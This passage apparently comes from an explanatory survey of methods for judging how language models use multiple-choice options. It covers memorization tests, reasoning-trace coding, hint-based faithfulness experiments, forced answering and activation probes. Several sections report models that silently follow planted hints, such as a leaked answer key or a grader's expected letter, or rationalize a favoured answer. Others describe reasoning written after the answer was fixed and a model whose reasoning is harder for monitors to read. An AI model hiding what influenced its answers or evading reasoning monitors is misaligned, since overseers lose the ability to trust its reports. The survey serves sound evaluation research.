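The positions of the chosen answers are more informative. The last column gives the percentage of questions on which a model chose one of the first ten options, minus the percentage on which the correct answer was among them. For HyperCLOVA X Think the difference was 53 points, so with 100 options it often defaulted to options near the start of the list. The Gemini models' errors were spread throughout the list, which suggests that they confused similar sentences.

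A longer list of options also makes the prompt longer, so Lee and Son tested whether length was the problem by adding irrelevant text to the prompts in eight ways. With 100 options, accuracy varied by less than 14 points across these versions for the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, but by 47 points for HyperCLOVA X Think on the simpler distractors. Length is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for that model. These results all come from a single spelling task, in which the model can check each sentence on its own, so they may not apply to items that require comparing options.

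Adding distractors can also add cues to the correct answer. Raman and colleagues hid the questions and adjusted the scores for the number of options. They found that two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than on MMLU, which has four.

### Memorized answers

A model trained on a test item can answer it without evaluating the question or the options. It may have memorized the letter of the correct option, which reordering the options would reveal. It may have memorized the wording of that option, such as "arid and parched", and look for it in the list. Or it may have memorized the set of four options and which one was labeled correct, so that it can answer even without seeing the question.

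Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, deliberately produced this last kind of memory by training Llama 2 7B on the test items of 15 MMLU subjects. Training raised the model's accuracy when given only the options from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects it had not trained on. In the same experiment with Llama 3 8B on a Chinese benchmark, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on the seen subjects and only from 32.0% to 34.4% on the unseen ones. General cues that carry over between subjects would have raised accuracy on both groups, so most of the gain must come from memory of the particular items.

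This shows that memorized items can raise choices-only scores, but not that they explain the scores of released models. To test released models, Cao and colleagues kept the correct option and replaced the distractors with wrong options from other items in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's choices-only accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, while shuffling the original options made almost no difference. They conclude that models have memorized particular combinations of options. But the drop could also occur because new distractors make it harder to infer the missing question, which Balepur and colleagues found models can sometimes do.

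Cao and colleagues also built a detector that hides the question, shuffles the options four times and flags an item as memorized if the model answers correctly at least twice. In their test, it flagged 84.7% of the items a model had trained on, and 76.4% of the items it flagged were ones the model had trained on. However, those training items all came from HellaSwag and the others all came from MMLU. Training on HellaSwag could also have taught the model that benchmark's cues, so HellaSwag items left out of training would have been a fairer comparison.

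Sánchez Salido and colleagues' none-of-the-above edit doesn't separate reasoning from memory as cleanly as they suggest. Their rationale is that the new correct option has no link to the question. But a model that remembers "arid and parched" and finds it missing has a good reason to choose "None of the other answers", so memory could help on the edited item too.

Their comparison of public and private items gives modest evidence that memory plays a role. The average relative drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public. The two sets differ in subjects and partly in the number of options, which could explain a gap of this size. The average drop on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish translation. On the entrance questions, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English translation. These averages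 contradict their claim that drops were larger in the original language, as one would expect if models had memorized the originals.

Paraphrasing the correct option is a gentler way to test whether a model has memorized its wording. If C becomes "very dry, with little rain", the right answer is still in the list, so the model doesn't have to choose an unusual option or object to the question. A model that understands the options should still choose C, while one that looks for "arid and parched" won't find it. The paraphrase has to match the original in length and precision, because a vaguer version would make the item harder and a longer one could add a cue. Rewording a distractor in the same way is a control, because a model that reacts to any change of wording should react to that one too. A model may also pass because it has memorized the content of the answer rather than its exact words,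 which is hard to distinguish from knowing that deserts are dry.

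## What written reasoning shows about the use of options

The tests so far use the letters a model picks to infer how it uses the options. When a model reasons in writing, an evaluator can also read the reasoning trace to see whether it discusses the options. But the trace may leave out the reasons the model picked its letter. Researchers nonetheless often treat traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought, another name for written reasoning, also regarded it as a way to interpret the model.

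### Features to record

Coding a trace means recording the same features of every trace by fixed rules, so that an evaluator can count them. Here are two invented traces for the desert item:

> *Matching:* Deserts get very little rain. The environment must therefore be extremely dry. Option C, "arid and parched", means the same thing. The answer is C.

> *Elimination:* Option A is wrong because grass does not cover a desert. Option B is wrong because a desert is not tropical. Option D contradicts itself, since nothing is both damp and dry. That leaves C.

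| Feature | Matching trace | Elimination trace |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of an option | Third sentence | First sentence |
| First statement of an answer | Second sentence, in the model's own words | Fourth sentence |
| Number of options discussed | One | Three, with C only named |
| Options rejected for a reason | None | Three |
| Does the final letter follow? | Yes | Yes, if exactly one option is correct |

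The matching trace would make equal sense with different distractors, while the elimination trace depends on them. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model compared the options only in the elimination case. All four options were in the prompt before the model began writing, so the phrase "extremely dry" may come from knowledge of deserts or from having just processed "dry" in options A and D.

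Coders need rules for deciding when a trace mentions an option. They might count an option only when its letter or several of its words appear. They should also record whether the answer comes before or after the discussion of the options. If C is given as the answer in the second sentence and objections to A, B and D come later, those objections can't have produced the initial answer, though they could still have affected the final one.

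### Scores with and without reasoning

Balepur and colleagues used models' written reasoning to study how they choose an answer when the question is missing. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model saw either the full item or the options alone, and answered both with and without written reasoning.

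Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It raised accuracy on full items in 27 combinations according to the study's introduction, but in 25 according to the results section. The study doesn't explain the difference. The results section describes its 25 gains as significant, so the 27 probably includes two that were not.

The 15 also seems to include only significant gains. The appendix lists choices-only scores for six of the models on ARC and MMLU, and reasoning raised accuracy in 9 of those 12 combinations, in one case by about a point. If the 15 included every small gain, only 6 of the other 24 combinations could have improved. The 25 should therefore probably be compared with the 15.

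Reasoning improved accuracy more when models saw the question than when they saw only the options. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA items directly, they scored about as well without the question as with it, but the gap was noticeably wider when they reasoned first. Raising the effort setting of three models lengthened their traces but didn't improve choices-only accuracy much. Balepur and colleagues infer that the models may solve the items in similar ways regardless of trace length. But longer traces didn't significantly improve accuracy on full items either, so this result isn't specific to guessing from the options.

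### Strategies in the traces

One author read 180 choices-only traces on ARC, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and sorted the reasoning into categories over two rounds. A trace can belong to more than one category.

| Category | What the model writes | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Something it knows about an option | Needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
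| Elimination | A reason to discard an option | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Patterns | A property of the options | Three of these resources are non-renewable |
| Inferring the question | A guess at the missing question, which it then answers | The question is probably about getting reliable results |
| Shallow cues | A simple cue that needs no relevant skill | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |
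| Inconsistency | Reasoning that does not support the answer | No prediction is possible, followed by a choice of D |

Another author independently labelled 20 of the traces, and the two agreed 93% of the time. This must refer to individual labels rather than whole traces, since 93% of 20 is not a whole number. Raw agreement overstates the coders' reliability when labels are rare. If two coders each gave a label to a random 10% of traces, they would agree on 82% of traces (0.1² + 0.9²), mostly because both left it off. A kappa for each category would correct for chance agreement, but 20 traces contain too few examples of the rarer categories to estimate it well.

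Of these strategies, Balepur and colleagues count only shallow cues as a shortcut, but shallow cues are hard to separate from the other strategies. In one item, the options for what best demonstrates an exothermic reaction are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini picked the engine without seeing the question, and its written reasoning was that the engine is the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The team calls this shallow, although the reasoning also refers to a property of the options.

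Their best evidence that the models do more than exploit cues comes from the models' guesses at the missing question. On ARC, the guess matched the question in meaning in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of those where it failed, compared with 77% and 13% on MMLU. Attempting a guess did not in itself predict success on ARC (p = 0.91), so the accuracy of the guess mattered. BenchMarker's screening procedure relies on the same idea, and in both cases a correct guess could come from memory of the item. No guess reproduced the original question exactly, which is evidence against verbatim recall but not against a looser memory.

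Shallow cues were more common in failures. On ARC, the odds of a correct answer were roughly half as high when these cues were present. The study also describes inconsistent traces as a significant predictor of failure, but its table gives p = 0.067, above the 0.05 threshold. On MMLU, no category predicted success or failure.

The team also coded traces for the same items with the question restored, which is closer to an ordinary test. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and remarked on patterns. Shallow remarks usually came after the model had solved the item. In one case, it solved the item and then added that some of the listed speeds were too fast for a turtle. A coder who counted such remarks without noting where they occurred would overestimate how much they mattered.

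The prompt's instruction to use "any strategy necessary" may also have shaped the models' strategies. With a more standard prompt, the choices-only accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on ARC fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. The team attributes such drops mainly to models declining to answer.

A trace is more convincing when it correctly predicts the effect of an edit to the options. When Balepur and colleagues replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a correct answer but is found in a kitchen, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. This result supports the explanation in the original trace, but it comes from one item that the team selected as an illustration.

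### Three checks on the traces

Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on whether the reasoning traces were faithful before relying on them. All three gave favourable results, but the team calls the traces "soft evidence" rather than proof.

The researchers first compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. Most models kept the same answer far more often than random choice would produce, so asking for reasoning did not greatly change their behaviour. This makes the reasoning traces more useful for understanding answers given without reasoning. But the answers would also agree if the model had settled on one before it began reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers often take such agreement as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which is produced after the conclusion is established. Its own experiments complicate that reading,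 because answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model had strong initial beliefs, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely where those beliefs were weak.

In the next check, GPT-5 read traces from the three models and predicted which option each had chosen. It was right more than 90% of the time, so the traces were consistent with the answers, but it could not tell from them which answers were correct. This consistency doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answers, because GPT-5 would predict C just as easily if a model had settled on C first and then written a paragraph in favour of it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's reasoning does not necessarily cause its answer just because it comes first.

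The last check planted cues in 42 ARC items that the three models had answered correctly. The team made one of four edits to the options:

- duplicating the correct option;
- adding a synonym of it;
- replacing it with nonsense, such as "banana";
- turning it into a false statement.

A trace failed if the model kept its answer without mentioning the edit, and no traces failed. In one example, the options included "an electron" twice. The model noted the duplication in its trace, suggested that it might indicate the intended answer, and chose the first copy.

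This rule is lenient, because a model also passes if it changes its answer without mentioning the edit. Other researchers count an unexplained change in response to a cue as unfaithful. Replacing the correct option with "banana" almost forces a change, so that version is easy to pass. The planted cues were also conspicuous, and a model that mentions a duplicate option may still not mention a slightly longer one. Even with no failures in 42 items, a true failure rate of up to about 7% would remain plausible.

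A broader objection applies to all three checks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

### Hints that change the answer

Planting a hint toward a particular option is a stricter test, because the evaluator then knows something that influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's solved examples so that the correct answer was always A. Models then chose A more often on new items, but the pattern rarely appeared in their written reasoning, where other reasons were given for the answer.

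*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a larger 2025 experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into MMLU and GPQA items. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young adapted the method for 12 open reasoning models and 498 items. Each model answered an item without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted the model as influenced if it switched to that option. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

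| Content of the hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

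Acknowledgment of the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young says likely reasons for the difference are more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

Another of Young's cues always moved the wrong target option to position A. It influenced only 186 of 5,976 answers, or about 3%, and without repeated runs in the same order, some of those changes may be noise. Turpin and colleagues gave the model examples in which A was always correct, so it had a pattern to learn. Young's cue is closer to an ordinary order test because a single item with a wrong option at A contains no such pattern. Its small effect therefore doesn't show that current models are immune to the pattern Turpin and colleagues used.

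An evaluator who checks only the explanation given with the final letter will miss much of what the model wrote about the cues. With a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

A trace that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily misleading. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful, since a short text can't contain everything that influenced an answer. When they allowed models more computation, the models mentioned hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning in the trace. In the desert item, a hint toward A might lead a model to write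 about dry grasslands and then choose A because of what it wrote. The trace would help cause the answer without showing that the idea came from the hint.

### A second model as coder

A second model can code thousands of traces, but its results depend heavily on what it counts as acknowledgment. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic coders to the same 10,276 traces from influenced answers. A set of search patterns found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also checked the traces that matched no pattern, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone found acknowledgment in 69.7%.

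The coders disagreed most about the professor hint. The kappa between the panel method and Claude was 0.06 for this hint, compared with 0.42 for the grader hint. In 883 cases only the panel method found an acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Claude did. Young explains the disagreement with traces that mention the professor's choice of B, analyze the chemistry and report arriving at B as well. The search patterns count the mention as an acknowledgment, but Claude looks for dependence, meaning that the hint served as a reason for the answer, and takes the analysis as a sign that it did not.

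The choice of coder also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Claude. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which coder was more accurate, and people might also disagree about such traces.

When a model codes multiple-choice transcripts, it is safer to have it record narrow features, such as whether the trace names option B and gives a reason against it, than to have it judge whether B influenced the answer, which the text may not show. Even a narrow feature can be hard to code. The extractor that Molfese and colleagues tested missed nearly all the traces whose final letter contradicted the reasoning.

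The coder also has to read the whole trace and understand it. Young's panel saw only the first 4,000 characters, roughly 1,000 tokens, although one model's median trace was 3,818 tokens long. A coder with that limit would miss options that the model rejects late. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how accurately weaker models solved problems when given progressively longer opening portions of a trace. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, those from leading open models did relatively poorly on this measure. Helping a weaker model solve a problem is a different task from coding, but the result is a reason to check a small coder against human readers.

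### Reasons that fit a favoured answer

Adding hints makes a prompt artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without adding any. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten responses to each question. The correct answer to one question in each pair is yes, and the other is no. A model biased towards "no" will sometimes answer no to both, and its traces then have to support contradictory conclusions.

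Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory answers about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked if the river was south of the salt flat, it compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked if the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. One of those responses included the argument that the comparison had no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each trace looks plausible on its own, so a coder who read only one would miss the inconsistency.

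Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, answers to similar questions leaned toward yes or no overall, and the error went in the direction of that lean. GPT-4o mini met these conditions on 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04% (two pairs). The team rechecked three models with a stronger judge model, which agreed with 99.3% of the labels on individual responses.

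Some of these cases may not be rationalizations, because changing the order of the names might also change which facts the model recalls. In a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs, the facts differed between the traces but the type of argument did not, so faulty recall could explain them. In a median of 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Flawed questions can also make reasoning look unfaithful. Before the team improved its filter for ambiguous questions, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

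A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. The same study describes a competition problem that asks for which positive integers n an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered n = 1, but its reasoning tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that such mismatches become more common as problems get harder. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are often more useful for discounting an unreliable output than for certifying a correct one. In a multiple-choice transcript, a rejection based on a false claim is therefore informative, but a sensible paragraph on each option is weak evidence that the model reached its answer by comparing them.

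### How readable the newest models' reasoning is

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a warning that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text. It says the findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring. But the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations as well. Another passage of the card, quoted by the technology site The Stack, says that monitorability fell across most output lengths.

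These evaluations measure whether a trace reveals misbehaviour, not whether it accurately describes how the model weighed four options. They are most relevant to benchmark transcripts in which a model may have used a leaked answer key or a planted hint. If Astra's trace doesn't mention the hint, that is probably weaker evidence that the model didn't use it than it would have been for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluations give little reason to think that Astra's traces on ordinary items are also less faithful.

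How much a trace reveals also depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to answer the item. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps with tasks requiring memory or planning, instead of as a narrative of everything the model did. Models can often answer multiple-choice items correctly without written reasoning. Traces should be more informative on items that a model consistently gets wrong when it answers directly and right when it reasons in writing.

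Changes in architecture could reduce models' need to write out their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times. This allows more computation before the model writes anything. The experts Fortune spoke to worried mainly that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

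Outside evaluators often don't have the raw trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. A summary may mention only two options when the trace discussed all four, and it may state the answer earlier than the trace did. Evaluators should therefore code summaries and raw traces separately and not compare counts between them.

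## Finding when the answer is fixed: forced answers and probes

A model can discuss each option long after its answer is fixed. To find out when the answer became fixed, an evaluator has to detect it before the model states it. Forced answering interrupts the reasoning trace and requires the model to give an answer letter. Probing tries to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations.

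### Cutting the trace short

Forced answering goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues called it early answering. It has four steps:

1. The model answers an item in the ordinary way, and the evaluator saves the trace and the final letter.
2. The evaluator cuts the trace at a chosen point, such as 0%, 20% or 40% of its length, and discards the rest.
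3. The evaluator adds text that ends the reasoning and asks for a letter at once, then records the letter or the probabilities of all the letters.
4. After many items, the evaluator plots the share of forced letters that match the final letter at each cut.

If the curve is high from the start, the written reasoning rarely changes the answer. If it climbs only near the end, the answer kept changing until then. On four-option items, the curve's floor is about 25% rather than zero, because forced letters chosen at random would match the final letter that often.

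Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 traces per item and cut each trace after every sentence. The traces were short by current standards, averaging four sentences. They summarized the result for each benchmark as the area above the curve, which is 0 if every forced letter matches the final one.

| Benchmark | Area above the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
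|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only a point. Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning can be faithful without being useful. It could also happen because a model that assigns similar probabilities to two options may change its letter after almost any added text.

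Larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning text. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

Cutting a trace removes its content but also disrupts the format that the model is used to. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) separated the two effects in a different task, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Cutting the trace changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so the first result doesn't show that the decisions depended strongly on the reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back toward the original ones, so the content had a modest effect. Forced-answer tests on multiple-choice items need the same filler control.

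### Locating the commitment point

The commitment point is the earliest point in a response from which the final answer can be predicted and no longer changes. Suppose that a model ends its trace on the desert item with C, and that forced answers at six cuts give these invented probabilities:

| Share of the trace kept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
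| 40% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

C leads before the model has written anything, but this doesn't count as commitment because A overtakes it at 20%. C leads again from 40% onward, so 40% is the commitment point if the evaluator looks only at the most probable letter. If the rule also requires a probability of at least 0.8, the commitment point moves to 60%. Studies that use different thresholds will therefore report different commitment points for the same trace. The spacing of the cuts also limits how precisely the point can be located, since C may have retaken the lead anywhere between 20% and 40%.

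*LIFT* (2025) uses a graded measure that needs no threshold. For an answer *a*, a question *q* and a trace with steps r₁ to rₙ, the value of everything from step i onward is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Cutting the invented trace at 40% lowers the natural log of C's probability by ln(0.98/0.52) = 0.63, while cutting it at 60% lowers it by 0.14. C is the most probable letter at both cuts, so a plot of whether the letters match would not show this difference.

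Either way, the evaluator identifies the point in hindsight and from a single trace. C may have remained the leading answer after 40% only because of what the model happened to write next. Sampling many continuations from the same cut would show how often they end with a different answer, but this takes a lot of compute for long traces.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many items and saves its hidden states at a chosen layer and position. The researcher labels each state, usually with the model's final answer, then fits a small classifier to predict the label from the state and tests it on new items. High accuracy means that the states contain information about the answer the model will give.

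The labels used to train a probe determine what it can detect. If the labels are letters, a probe may do well because the model favours C. If they are the correct answers instead of the model's own, the probe learns to predict the answer key. When the labels are uneven, the probe's accuracy needs a majority baseline for comparison, as in the choices-only test. In the conversation task, speaking up was right in only about 13% of cases, so always predicting silence would match the key about 87% of the time.

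The meaning of a probe's result depends on where in the reasoning the probe is placed. A probe placed after "the answer must be C" can recover the letter from those words. When Mendi and Bent placed a probe at the end of the reasoning, it predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.976 (0.5 is chance). This is weak evidence about what happened earlier, because the model may have already written down its decision by then.

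Before the reasoning began, the probe of the model's activations reached 0.664, while a classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 0.631. The activations therefore added almost nothing to what the text already revealed, and the probe's score is little evidence of an early decision. The same test on a version of the model fine-tuned to answer directly gave 0.997 against a text baseline of 0.621, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

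*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. A probe on hidden states reached an AUC of 0.683, barely above the 0.681 from the model's output probabilities combined with simple features of the question. The probe had a larger advantage at ranking a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, where question difficulty can't help. Across 73 such pairs, it ranked 74% correctly, compared with 52% for the baseline. But the correct answer usually came later in its trace than the incorrect one, so the probe may have partly detected timing.

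### Three readings of the same trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined probes and forced answers with a third method that uses only the text. They studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option questions from two benchmarks. These were MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with labels for faulty questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

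The forced answer worked much as described above. The text monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace up to a given step and named the letter the reasoning model had committed to, or answered "N/A". It was instructed not to solve the item and not to treat mere discussion of an option as support for it.

The team's probe pools the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. They trained it on MMLU traces cut at random lengths. Averaged over all positions in R1's held-out MMLU responses, it predicted the final letter 88.0% of the time. A plain linear probe, which uses one token's hidden state at a time, was right only 31.9% of the time, barely above the chance level of about 28%. If the team had tried only the linear probe, they might have concluded that the hidden states did not contain the answer.

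As a check, they trained the pooling probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28.2%, so the probe is unlikely to be solving the items by itself. This check doesn't replace a text-only baseline, since a probe trained on true labels could still learn which wordings tend to go with which answers. There is some evidence against this in R1, where probes did much worse on the first 20 or so layers even though the wording is available from the start. In GPT-OSS, however, probes had some success even on the first few layers.

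On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the first step, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and rose together. Boppana and colleagues summarized this pattern by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaging the difference in slope between the monitor and each other method. A value near 0 means the two improved at the same rate.

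| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond genuine and the reasoning on MMLU performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. The difference is large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. The probes were not trained on GPQA-Diamond, so poor transfer could have lowered their early accuracy there. Forced answers need no training and show the same pattern, so poor transfer is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

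A model can also lean toward an answer from the start even when the gap is small. At the beginning of R1's GPQA-Diamond traces, at least one of the probe and the forced answer was right on about 60% of items. Two methods that each scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would cover at most 50% of items between them, even if they were never right on the same one. R1 therefore had some early leanings on hard questions too.

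The monitor adds to the gap on MMLU because it counts a trace that gives good reasons for option C without endorsing it as not yet revealing the answer. The measure therefore depends on how late a model states its choice as well as how early it makes it.

As Lanham and colleagues would have predicted, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose with model size among the smaller models distilled from R1, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion, still well below the figure for R1 itself. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of forced answers dropped in the second half of the trace. This is probably because the sudden stop made the models produce a letter that suited the unfinished sentence, rather than because they held less information about their coming answer as they went on. That is a reason not to rely on forced answers alone.

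### Traces that go over the options again

One of R1's MMLU traces would look much like careful comparison to an evaluator reading it. The item is about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave B a probability above 90% right after the prompt. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's output did not change.

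The probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish in 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces (41%) and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 (24%). In these traces, counting the options discussed would measure the model's writing habits more than how it chose its answer.

In another trace, the text and the probe changed together. On an item about the output of a line of Python code, R1 at first favoured B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probe passed 90% after the model had reviewed each option. At step 38 the model considered that the question specified Python 3 and then corrected itself, and the probe shifted at about the same time.

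To see whether such corrections are usually real, the team had the monitor mark every step at which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. R1's consistently confident traces contained 2.0 of these turns per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in its other traces. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. A "wait" in the trace therefore signals real uncertainty more often than not, but a difference of about two to one doesn't support the abstract's claim that these turns occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief.

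The timing is even less clear. The team looked for turns within ten steps of a jump of at least 20 points in the probe's leading answer. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU were about twice as common after such jumps as in stretches without one, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the size of the window and the jump. An evaluator can treat frequent backtracking as evidence that an item was hard for the model, but can't use a particular "wait" to tell when the model changed its mind.

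The probe's confidence was also well calibrated for R1, so the team used it to test whether the later text was unnecessary. When they stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

### Decoding and steering an answer before the reasoning

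In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning, so its predictions could not come from the reasoning text. They used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each item had two options, yes and no, in random order. The probe predicted whether the answer was yes or no rather than its letter, so a simple preference for A or B cannot explain the predictions.

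The probe used a simple vector, *w*, which was the average activations for items the model went on to answer with yes, minus the average for items it went on to answer with no. A new item counted as a likely yes if its activations pointed in the direction of *w*. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task.

The team also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For 50 correct responses per combination, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

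| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answer changed with an ellipsis | Answer changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

In the anachronism task, Qwen 2.5 7B leaned toward an answer before it began reasoning, but had not settled on it. A probe applied before the first word separated the model's eventual answers perfectly to three decimals, and removing the reasoning changed only 6% of them. Misleading reasoning, however, changed 78%. A probe can therefore predict an answer almost perfectly before the reasoning starts, even when later text could still change it.

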